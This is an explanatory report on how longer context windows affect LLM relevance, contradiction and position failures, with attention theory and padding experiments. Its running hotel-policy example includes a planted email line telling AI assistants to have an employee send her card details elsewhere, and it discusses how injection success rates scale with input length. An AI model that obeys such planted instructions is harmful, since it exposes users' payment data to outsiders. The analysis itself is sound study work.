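# Do Longer Context Windows Reduce or Worsen Relevance, Contradiction and Injection Failures?

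## Context windows and the failures in question

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting each piece, or token, from the text before it. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once. The window has to fit any material the model is given, such as a contract the user wants checked, the earlier turns of a conversation, and the instructions of the company that runs the service. The model works without whatever doesn't fit. In mid-2023, many windows held only a few thousand words. In late 2026, the leading commercial models accept about a million tokens, or some 2,500 pages, so a user who once had to pick out the relevant documents can hand over the whole folder.

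A model can make five kinds of error with the text in its context window. It can miss the passage that answers the question, rely on the wrong one of two contradictory statements, be swayed by the order of the material, lose track of which instruction applies, or obey an instruction that an outsider has planted in a document. A larger window could make any of these errors rarer or more common, for reasons that differ with each.

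### Tokens, windows and input length

Models process text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and long words become several tokens. As a rule of thumb, Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words.

Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, compares the window to a working memory, distinct from the far larger body of text used to train the model. The window includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every earlier message, documents and images, tool descriptions and results, and the model's reasoning and answer. Input and output therefore share one limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

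Input length is the number of tokens someone sends in one call. It can be far below the window, and the model does not have to process the unused space. The same model can also have different limits in different products. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a limit of 500,000 tokens in the chat product, 1 million in the programming tool Claude Code and 200,000 in Claude Cowork.

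IBM's *What is a context window?* explains that text that does not fit in the window must be truncated or summarised. Anthropic's programming interface rejects an input that exceeds the window. Its chat product summarises older messages as a conversation nears the limit, which engineers call compaction.

Attention is the operation a model uses to draw information from earlier text. In the standard design, before producing each new token, the model scores how much each earlier token matters to the current position, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. The share a stretch of text receives is its attention weight. Each of the model's layers runs many of these operations in parallel, and training determines which tokens score high. Because the shares have a fixed total, adding text reduces the share left for the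 existing text by an amount that depends on the scores.

Documents, emails and the developer's instructions all reach the model as one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text inside documents or tool results has no authority. The model has to learn this ranking because the attention mechanism does not enforce it.

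### From a few thousand tokens to a million

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, has compiled the window sizes of models released from May 2023 to June 2025. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives current sizes, taken from the vendors' own pages. A few of the steps:

| Date | Model | Window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard version (OpenAI) | 4,000 |
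| June 2023 | GPT-4, standard version (OpenAI) | 8,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2,000,000 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10,000,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,000,000 |

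Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows were growing about thirtyfold a year. If that pace had held after Llama 4 Scout, the longest windows would now exceed a billion tokens. The big laboratories have instead settled at around a million. Google reached that figure in early 2024, and its *What is a long context window?* recounts that the company first planned for 128,000 tokens but went from 32,000 to a million in one step. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still had 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models at 200,000 in March 2024 but said they could accept more than a million, as the software developer Simon Willison noted when the company raised Claude Sonnet 4 to a million in 2025. The advertised size is therefore partly a commercial decision. Some newer firms still compete on length.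 Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, reported one such launch in December 2026.

Long-context pricing has also changed. Anthropic announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that a 900,000-token request would cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one. OpenAI charges double for GPT-6 Astra input once a request passes 272,000 tokens, which slightly discourages very long inputs but doesn't rule them out.

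These figures don't measure how much text a model can use well. Epoch AI also used two benchmarks to estimate the longest input at which each model stays 80% accurate. The estimate was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a ten-million-token window, and about 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a one-million-token window.

### One question, 3 documents or 300

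Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant for the maximum she can claim per night for a hotel in Vienna. In the system prompt, the developer has instructed the assistant to give amounts in euros and name the clause it relies on.

In the short version of the case, she attaches her booking, a guide to the claim form, and the January 2026 travel policy, which sets the limit at €180 in clause 7. Each document is five pages long. At Anthropic's ratio of 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages, they total about 6,000 tokens, few enough to fit in GPT-4's context window in 2023.

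In the long version the assistant receives the same three documents and 297 more from the shared drive and the mailbox, about 600,000 tokens in all. (At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, without caching, the input costs about $12 instead of 6 cents.) Among the additions are:

- policies that look like the right one, such as the contractors' policy, with a hotel limit of €150;
- the travel policy of 2024, with a limit of €140 and no note that a later version has replaced it;
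- a finance memo from 2023 asking staff to state all travel amounts in US dollars until further notice, an instruction that the department has since withdrawn;
- an email from a booking site, into which an outsider has written a line asking AI assistants to have the employee send her card details to an outside address.

The right answer is still €180, under clause 7. That clause is the evidence, the passage on which the answer depends, and everything else in the input is a distractor. Some distractors cause much more trouble than others. Three hundred canteen menus would be neutral filler, since nothing in them resembles the question or offers a rival answer. The contractors' policy is a hard distractor. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a set of experiments by a company that makes retrieval software, makes a similar distinction between irrelevant content and distractors, and its examples show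 what a hard one looks like. The question is about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. In one distractor the advice comes from a professor, and in another it comes from the classmate, with "but not anymore" at the end.

With 300 documents, the assistant can fail in any of the five ways. It misses the evidence if it reports that it found no limit or quotes the contractors' €150. It follows the wrong side of a conflict if it answers €140 from the 2024 policy. The order of the documents affects its answer if it says €180 when the current policy comes last in the input and €140 when the old one does. (Researchers call the undue influence of text near the beginning a primacy effect, and that of text near the end a recency effect.) It loses track of which instruction applies if it follows the withdrawn memo and answers in dollars, or forgets the developer's request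 to name the clause. It obeys an injected instruction if it tells the employee to send her card details.

With three documents, most of these errors cannot occur, because the documents contain no conflicting limit, withdrawn memo or planted line. The assistant could still overlook clause 7 or leave out its number.

### Why more room might help, and why it might hurt

The first argument for a larger window is that a smaller one leaves text out. Two thirds of the 600,000 tokens would not fit into a window of 200,000. If the software cuts the input at the limit, it may cut the current policy. If it summarises, the summary may keep "hotel limit €140" and drop the year. Some chat interfaces discard the oldest messages first, as Anthropic notes, and those may include the one in which the user explained that she is an employee and not a contractor.

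To avoid simply cutting material to fit, developers usually add a retrieval step, in which a search program picks the documents most relevant to the question and passes only those to the model. Anthropic's Projects feature works this way. But if the search ranks the contractors' policy and the 2024 version above the current one, the model never receives the right answer. A window that holds all 300 documents removes that point of failure. It also removes the need to break long material into pieces, which is the advantage that NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* highlights.

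Longer context can help a model handle contradictions. If the input contains only the 2024 policy, the model will answer €140, because nothing there contradicts that figure. With both versions, it can compare the dates. The added text creates a conflict within the input, but that conflict is useful if the model detects it and resolves it correctly.

The case for harm starts from the same 297 documents, which bring more look-alikes, more outdated statements, and more text by people the company has no reason to trust. They also increase exposure to injected instructions. If each document independently has a probability *p* of containing a planted instruction, the chance that at least one of *n* documents contains one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were one in 200, a figure chosen purely for illustration, that chance would be 1.5% for three documents and 78% for 300. The risk also depends on the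 attack success rate, the share of contaminated inputs on which the model follows the planted instruction, and that rate could rise, fall or stay the same as the input grows.

Longer inputs may also reduce accuracy by themselves. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot". Because it sells million-token windows, it has little incentive to invent the problem. Chroma tested 18 models and found that performance fell on every task as inputs grew longer, even when the added text was unrelated to the question. Chroma has a commercial interest in that result, and the models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Google, however, reports that Gemini 4 Neon scores 95.2% on a test of following links through a large network, at input lengths between 256,000 and a million tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential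 implications of long context inference* describes failures in long working sessions, where models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before their windows are full.

### Larger capacity and longer inputs are separate questions

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating two questions as one: what happens when the window grows but the text stays the same, and what happens when people use the larger window to add text.

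If the limit is raised from 200,000 tokens to a million for the three documents, the input is still 6,000 tokens long, and the higher limit alone gives no reason for the answer to change. This is hard to test cleanly because developers often lengthen a window by altering the model. Rickard, in *The Context Length Observation*, gives the example of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, extending its window from 4,000 tokens to 16,000. An old model with a small window and a new one with a large window also differ in their training, so if the new one answers better, the larger window may not be the reason.

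Going from 3 documents to 300 makes the input a hundred times longer and also introduces conflicting statements. Adding 297 unrelated documents would change only the length. A study that reports only the combined effect cannot show which change caused the harm.

The answer also depends on what the long input replaces. The full set of 300 documents may well do better than three picked by a fallible search program, because the full set is certain to include clause 7. But if someone has picked the three perfectly, the other 297 can add hardly anything except risk.

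is as much as anyone can honestly answer until someone names the comparison.

Shortening an input removes distractors, which should help, but it may also remove evidence, which must hurt. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) cut the inputs of BABILong, a test that scatters short facts through long stretches of prose, to a quarter of their length. Dropping the middle left the facts intact in fewer than 1% of the samples, and all four models scored lower. When Arjmandi kept the facts and cut only the prose around them, two models improved and the other two held steady. The first test alone would have misleadingly suggested that models need long inputs.

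### What each kind of evidence can establish

Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they support different conclusions. Theoretical work derives mathematically, under stated assumptions, how each token's share of attention must change as the context grows. It can show that some dilution is unavoidable, or that a model could prevent it, but not how often a trained model will misquote a hotel limit.

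Controlled experiments come closest to showing causes. The experimenter keeps the question and the evidence fixed and varies one thing, such as the amount of filler, the number of look-alikes or the position of the current policy. But these tests are artificial, since few real folders consist of one planted sentence among unrelated essays.

In security tests, researchers plant instructions in the input and count how often the model follows them. This attack success rate applies only to the attacks they tried, and a patient attacker will try others. To measure the effect of length, researchers must also run the same attack in short and long inputs.

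Benchmarks test many models on the same tasks, so they show progress over time. They are weaker evidence of what caused that progress, because a newer model differs from its predecessor in much more than its context window. In some benchmarks, longer inputs also make the task harder, as Chroma points out about network puzzles.

Trials that compare full input with selected input test the choice a developer actually faces between sending all 300 documents and letting a search program pick a few. Their results depend on the documents and the quality of the search, and the trials need to record whether the selected input still contained the evidence.

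Observations of deployed systems show which failures happen outside the laboratory and what harm they cause. But these observations rarely include the same request with a shorter input, so even a well-documented case of an assistant obeying an email planted among 299 other documents doesn't show whether those documents contributed to the failure.

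## What attention theory predicts about longer inputs

The equations for attention use only the text in the input, not the size of the context window, so a larger limit changes nothing by itself. Sending 300 documents about the Vienna hotel instead of three changes the calculation. How much it changes depends on where the travel policy appears among the documents and how closely the others match the question.

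### How a model divides its attention

The standard design turns scores into shares with the softmax function. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the attention weight on the evidence as

*a* = exp(*s*) / [exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*s*ᵢ)]

Here *a* is the weight, *s* is the score of the evidence, *s*ᵢ is the score of distractor number *i*, and Σ adds up the terms for all *N* distractors. The expression exp(*s*) means 2.718 raised to the power *s*. It is never zero, so every distractor takes some share, however small. It also turns differences in score into ratios, so a lead of one point makes a token count 2.7 times as much, and a lead of five points makes it count 148 times as much.

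Only differences in score matter, so the formula is simpler in terms of margins. A distractor's margin, Δᵢ, is the number of points by which the evidence outscores it. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*s*) gives

*a* = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−Δᵢ)]

A distractor with a margin of 0 counts as much as the evidence. With a margin of 1, it counts 0.37 times as much, and with a margin of 5, only 0.007 times as much.

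This implies that contradictory documents can split attention between them. If the 2024 travel policy matches the question exactly as well as the current one, the current policy's margin is 0 and it receives at most half the attention. With four equally well-matched outdated versions, it receives at most a fifth, even if the input contains nothing else. Attention can favour the current policy only if the scores reflect the dates.

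### The first few look-alikes cost the most

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used softmax to work out what happens when hard distractors replace weak ones in an input of fixed length. If all passages are the same length and every token in a passage has the same score, the number of tokens per passage cancels out, which keeps the derivation short.

Let the input contain the evidence and *N* other passages, of which a share *p* are hard distractors. Each weak distractor adds *w* = exp(−weak margin) to the denominator, and each hard one adds *h* = exp(−hard margin). The weight on the evidence is

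*a*(*p*) = 1 / [1 + *N*(1 − *p*)*w* + *Nph*] = 1 / [1 + *Nw* + *pN*(*h* − *w*)]

The denominator, *D*, increases linearly with *p*, with slope *N*(*h* − *w*), which is positive because hard distractors have the smaller margin. The weight is 1/*D*. Its first derivative, −*N*(*h* − *w*)/*D*², is negative, so the weight always falls as *p* increases. Its second derivative, 2*N*²(*h* − *w*)²/*D*³, is positive, so the curve is convex and the fall becomes more gradual.

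For a numerical example, take 100 distractors, with a margin of 5 for weak ones and 1 for hard ones:

| Hard distractors among the 100 | Sum of all distractor terms | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 4.29 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 18.7 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 36.8 | 0.03 |

One hard distractor counts as much as 55 weak ones here, and the first ten hard distractors out of 100 cause 71% of the total fall in weight. Partial filtering therefore recovers little of the weight. If all 100 passages are hard distractors, replacing 90 of them with weak ones raises the weight only from 0.03 to 0.19, and replacing the last ten raises it to 0.60. The size of this effect depends somewhat on the scale. If accuracy follows the logarithm of the weight, the first ten hard distractors account for 37% of the loss, which is still far more than a tenth.

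The published lemma counts tokens but omits the length of the evidence passage because that passage is short compared with the distractors. As a result, the whole passage weighs no more than a single token. With 100 weak distractors of 100 tokens each, the lemma gives a weight of 0.015, instead of 0.60 when the passage's length is included. The weight still falls along a convex curve, since both versions are reciprocals of a rising line, but the lemma's absolute values are far too low.

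How sharp the initial drop is depends mainly on the gap between the weak and hard margins. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, Gao and colleagues measured margins of about 7 to 10 for weak distractors and 2 to 3 for hard ones. At the average gap of 5.83, one hard distractor token counts the same as 340 weak ones, so the example above is milder than their measurements.

### Neutral text needs a growing margin

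Weak distractors also add up. With a margin of 5 and no hard distractors, the weight on the evidence falls from 0.60 with 100 weak distractors to 0.13 with 1,000. Raising the margin to 8 brings the weight with 1,000 distractors up to 0.75, which more than makes up for the tenfold increase in text. Under softmax, then, neutral filler should dilute attention, but the dilution may be too small to matter if the model separates evidence from filler well.

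Rearranging the formula for *N* equally weak distractors gives the margin the model needs:

Δ = ln *N* + ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)]

To keep half the attention on the evidence, the margin must be 4.6 for 100 competitors, 6.9 for 1,000 and 13.8 for a million. Each tenfold increase in text requires another 2.3 points. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a margin growing at this logarithmic rate is enough to protect the evidence against any set of distractors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same rate and warns that ordinary training may not produce such a margin when relevant facts are rare and filler is plentiful.

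Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, showed that in a standard model with a finite vocabulary, attention scores stay within a fixed range however long the input is, so the margins between them cannot keep growing. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no single token among *n* can receive more than exp(δ)/*n* of the attention. Each attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer) must therefore spread its attention thinly once the input is long enough.

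The input length at which attention must become diluted could vary greatly between heads. When Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, δ averaged 5.7 across the heads and reached 14.8 in one of them. A head with the average value can give at most about 7% of its attention to any one of 4,000 tokens. The head with the highest value could in principle give 72% to one token among a million, if all the others had the lowest possible score. The theorem guarantees dilution as inputs grow without bound, but it doesn't prove that the sharpest heads become diluted within a million-token window.

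### All the competitors, or only the strongest

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) derives a slower rate, the square root of log *N*, because it considers only the strongest distractor. It treats the distractors' scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the evidence scores high enough that any one distractor has a 99.9% chance of scoring below it, the chance that all of them do is 90% for 100 distractors, 37% for 1,000 and nearly zero for 10,000.

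The evidence must therefore score higher as *N* grows, but not by much, because extreme values are rare in a normal distribution. The chance of a draw more than *z* standard deviations above the average falls roughly as exp(−*z*²/2). The highest of *N* draws lies about where that chance equals 1/*N*, which gives *z* = √(2 ln *N*). The evidence must outscore the average distractor by about σ√(2 ln *N*). With σ = 1, that is 3.7 points for 1,000 distractors and 5.3 for a million.

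Softmax, however, adds up the weights of all the distractors, including those with middling scores, so their total grows in proportion to *N*. If there are 1,000 distractors with σ = 1 and the evidence scores 4 points above their average, it outscores all of them about 97% of the time. But if a distractor with an average score has a weight of 1, the evidence has a weight of 55 and the distractors together have a weight of about 1,650, so the evidence receives only 3% of the attention.

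The evidence must therefore outscore its strongest rival to get a large share of the attention, but that isn't enough. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge this and identify the growing denominator as a second cause of failure. Their *N* also counts only distractors with a realistic chance of scoring close to the evidence, so three hundred canteen menus may add almost nothing to it. When they checked their assumptions on two small open models, the scores did not follow a normal distribution, and at 100 distractor sentences they were not independent either. The formula still came within 7% of the average highest score in Llama-3-8B, but in Gemma-3-4B the highest score was in one case about 50% above the prediction, so the formula is only a rough guide to scale.

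### Changing the softmax

The logarithmic requirement comes from softmax, which engineers can adjust or replace. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, proposed multiplying every score by the logarithm of the input length. A margin of Δ then becomes Δ ln *N*, and *N* distractors add up to *N* × exp(−Δ ln *N*), or *N*^(1 − Δ). As the input grows, this total shrinks if the margin is above 1 but still grows if it is below 1, so distractors that closely resemble the relevant text remain a problem.

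*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines a tunable version of this scaling for collections of about a million tokens, and a design that includes only some of the documents in the attention calculation. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) analyses a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. With this function, a fixed margin can preserve the evidence's attention weight at any length, provided the number of high-scoring tokens does not grow with the input. In practice that number may well grow, since a larger folder tends to contain more old policies.

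A model probably has to be trained with these changes. Gao and colleagues sharpened the attention of an already trained model by dividing its scores by 0.9, which widens every margin by 11%. Accuracy fell, and they suspect that the rest of the network had adapted to the original scores.

### Why the beginning and end can outweigh the middle

Document order, which has played no role so far, matters in a real model, partly because of causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an input has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among the tokens it can reach. After one layer, the last token is an equal mix of all three, and the second is an equal mix of the first two. The next layer blends these mixtures again, so the last token then draws 61% of its content from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself.

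*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the general formula for such equal attention. After *H* layers, text at relative position *x* (0 for the start of the input, 1 for the end) has an influence of (ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!, where 1 is the average. With two layers, text 1% of the way in has 4.6 times the average influence, text in the middle has 0.69 times the average, and the last words have almost none. This bias towards the beginning arises without training. Because the formula uses relative positions, doubling the input leaves the curve unchanged and halves each token's share of the total influence.

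Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that with causal masking, the first token's influence approaches 100% as layers are added, even when attention is unequal. Restricting each token to a window of recent ones slows this but doesn't stop it. The proof covers only single-head models made entirely of attention layers. The first token doesn't dominate in this way in deep commercial-style models, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to residual connections.

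A residual connection adds each layer's result to the token's existing content, which preserves some of that content. Herasimchyk and colleagues represent this as a blend, with a proportion λ from attention and 1 − λ from the existing content. When λ is small, information stays closer to the position where it entered, which favours text near the end, where the model begins its answer. They proved that the collapse happens in an infinitely deep model only if its layers' λ values add up to infinity. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, their calculation matched the measured influence of each position much more closely than one based on attention alone.

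Position encoding, which represents the order of tokens, can add to the advantage of late text. One method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score by a fixed amount for every token of distance from the current position. If that amount were 0.01, evidence 500 tokens further back than competing text would lose 5 points relative to it, enough to eliminate a comfortable lead. Another method, RoPE, rotates the vectors used to compute the scores by an angle that depends on position. According to Wu and colleagues, RoPE also weakens attention over distance, though less directly.

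Together, these effects can produce a U-shaped curve, in which text at the beginning and end has more influence than text in the middle. Researchers call the resulting failure "lost in the middle". Position could also determine which of two contradictory documents the model follows. If the two travel policies match the question equally well, a one-point advantage from position splits the attention 73 to 27, and swapping the documents reverses the split.

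The design tends to produce the U-shape, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) states that causal masking and residual connections have no proven universal tendency to produce it. Calculations with attention shares contain only positive numbers, so influences can only add up, but in a full network they can have opposite signs and cancel out. Early text has an advantage only if influences don't cancel across layers and inputs, and late text has one only if a task or an output step favours the end.

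### What the formulas leave out

The calculations above assume each score stays fixed as other text is added. In a real model, the scores in later layers depend on the text that earlier layers have processed. A note in the current policy saying that it replaces the 2024 version could lower the old policy's score, and a long run of similar policies could shift all of their scores. The gap that Gao and colleagues measured between weak and hard margins fell from 8.0 when 1% of distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were. The first hard distractors therefore do even more damage, relative to later ones, than the fixed-margin formula suggests.

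Models also have many heads and layers. A weight of 0.03 on clause 7 in one head doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer if another head gives the clause more weight, and the formulas don't specify how much attention is enough. In one small model, Liu found almost no loss until the weight on the evidence fell to about 0.35. Below that, the loss rose steeply.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have another way to recover. Bansal and colleagues proved that, within one attention layer, a newly written token can take up the evidence only in proportion to its attention weight on it. Writing more steps therefore helps little until the model finds the evidence. But if it does and writes "clause 7: €180", later steps can use that copy, which is short and close to the end of the context. The theory describes how hard it is to find the evidence the first time,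 but much less of what happens afterwards.

Finally, the attention formula doesn't mark text as instruction or data. The developer's request to name the clause, the withdrawn memo about dollars and the planted line about card details all enter as tokens with scores, and a high attention weight on some text doesn't mean the model will follow it. Adding documents dilutes attention to both the developer's instructions and the planted line. The system prompt may get more attention because it comes first, and an email near the end may get more because it is recent. The theory doesn't supply the scores and positions that determine which of them loses more, so it cannot predict whether the attack success rate rises or falls with length.

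## Experiments that separate input length from competing content

Researchers who have run controlled experiments disagree about whether length itself does harm. Some conclude that a longer input lowers a model's performance even when the added text is blank. Others find that thousands of neutral tokens do not lower performance, and that competing statements cause the failures.

Early padding experiments, two of which Liu cites, used short inputs. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) found that a single irrelevant sentence was enough to weaken a model's reasoning, and *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy et al., 2024) found that some padding had the same effect.

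### Essays, blank space and hidden text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the common assumption that a model able to find the relevant passage will use it as well in a long input as in a short one. They split problems that models usually solve into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and padding in between. The problems were school maths exercises (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and their own exercise, VarSum, in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

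In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy out the evidence and question word for word and counted any deviation as a failure. They could then compare how often a model found the text with how often it used it correctly.

The first padding consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham. Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the exam questions exactly, with or without 30,000 tokens of essays, but the essays cut its accuracy from 63% to 39%. On VarSum its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, although it still copied 83% of the problems. The "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title doesn't hold in every case. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral-7B, another small open model, copied only 69% of the exam questions exactly, down from 97%.

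Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues next padded the input with blank spaces. They also put the spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence and the question side by side. Finally, they masked the padding, which hid it from the attention mechanism but left the evidence and the question as many positions apart as before. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

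| Model and task | Essays | Spaces between evidence and question | Spaces before the evidence | Masked padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| Llama, maths | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Llama, exam questions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Llama, programming | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 66 | 28 | 17 | 34 |
| Mistral, maths | 34 | 30 | 8 | 15 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 20 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
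| Mistral, programming | 35 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

In one of their examples, the prompt gives a model x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly writes that x2 = 100, but then writes that it cannot work out x3 because it doesn't know x2.

The masking result is the most surprising because masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator. The evidence competes for attention with the same text as in the short version, so diluted attention cannot explain the loss.

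Three commercial models were generally less affected when the researchers put spaces between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every VarSum problem at every length. Gemini's maths score rose by 6 to 9 points with padding, and GPT-4o lost only 1 point on the exam questions at 30,000 tokens. The exception was a Claude Sonnet model, whose score on the exam questions fell from 82% to 15%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. The largest other loss in any commercial model at 30,000 tokens was 7 points. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points may be chance.

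### What the padding tests leave in place

None of these versions isolates length completely. Putting spaces before the evidence keeps the distance between the evidence and the question the same, but the model still processes thousands of visible spaces. Masking leaves the visible text unchanged but increases that distance.

If an experiment both masked the padding and put it before the evidence, the loss should nearly disappear. Both open models use RoPE, in which the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them, not on their absolute positions, so the calculation would be almost identical to the one for the short input. Length can do harm only through the text it adds or the distance it creates. It is not yet known whether ordinary text and ordinary distances do the same harm as blank space and masked gaps.

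### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues also proposed a two-step remedy. The model first copies out the relevant passages, then answers in a fresh call that contains only those passages and the question. In the hotel case, the assistant would copy clause 7 from the 300 documents and answer from the copy.

On maths problems with 26,250 tokens of essays, this method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 36% to 67%. The gains were smaller for GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a widely used test of long inputs. The largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens.

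Copying only the relevant documents clearly helped, but the gains don't prove that shortening the input was the reason. Mistral gained almost 6 points even when there was no padding to remove. On the easier RULER task, GPT-4o gained about 2 points at 4,000 tokens and nothing at 128,000, though one would expect a larger gain at 128,000 if length were the problem. Copying only the relevant documents also removes the distractors, which could account for much of the benefit.

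The method also fails when the model copies the wrong material in the first step. The open models often did this and then did worse than without the method, so the researchers left them out of the RULER test.

### Neutral text at the same length

Liu replied in 2026 with a much simpler task. Somewhere in the input is a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the input ends by asking for the river's code. In the neutral version, the surrounding text consists of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. In the competing version, it consists of sentences of the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns. Liu compared the versions at equal length, with the evidence in the same place, in five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts in training, and models of this size are tiny by current standards.)

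Adding neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Four of the five models stayed between 97% and 100% up to 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, stayed at 96% or above up to 32,000. The fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,000 tokens. Competing statements, however, cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu then masked the neutral text, as Du and colleagues had done with their padding. At 32,000 tokens, masking lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, whereas leaving the same text visible didn't lower it at all. Liu argues that training never includes gaps of thousands of empty positions, so masking measures how models react to an unfamiliar gap. The drop was much smaller for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

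This is a serious objection to using masked padding as a measure of length, at least in retrieval. For reasoning the case is weaker. Liu repeated the masking test on MMLU with two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, much like those in the original study. The comparison with visible text covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and inputs of about 4,000 tokens:

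| Padding in the exam questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces, visible | 36.0% |

Blank space lowered performance by 23 points, while ordinary text lowered it by less than 2, perhaps because long runs of spaces are as unfamiliar to the model as long gaps. The spaces did not cause such a drop at 2,000 tokens. The losses that Du and colleagues measured with spaces may therefore also exaggerate the effect of length.

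But the earlier study's result with essays still stands. Its main experiment used ordinary prose with no rival answers as padding, and the losses were mostly larger than with spaces. Liu overlooks this experiment when describing whitespace as the study's visible padding and concluding that only the masking test still supports a pure length effect. Essays may distract a small model in ways that random words don't, but they are much closer to the canteen menus in a real folder.

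### Rival answers did most of the damage

The competing version mixes two kinds of distractor. Most of its sentences give codes for other nouns, but because there are only 51 nouns, some give a different code for the river. On average, a 2,000-token input contains about three of these conflicting codes, and a 32,000-token input contains about 50.

Rivals caused nearly all the loss in accuracy, so what Liu calls competition is mostly contradiction. In inputs of up to 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a rival and 25% to 52% with at least one. Sentences about other nouns made almost no difference, although Liu could establish this only for short inputs, because every input of 4,000 tokens or more contained a rival.

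Liu measured the loss as the logarithm of the factor by which the added text reduces the probability of the right code. A loss of 0.69 means that the probability has halved, and a loss of 2.3 means that it has fallen to a tenth. The measured losses need a benchmark, because Liu describes nothing that would tell the model which of two codes for the river is the right one. A perfect reader who found the right code and *k* rivals could give each a probability of 1/(*k* + 1), which amounts to a loss of ln(*k* + 1). No strategy does better on average. The figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,000 tokens compare with that minimum as follows:

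| Rival codes | Measured loss | Loss of a perfect reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
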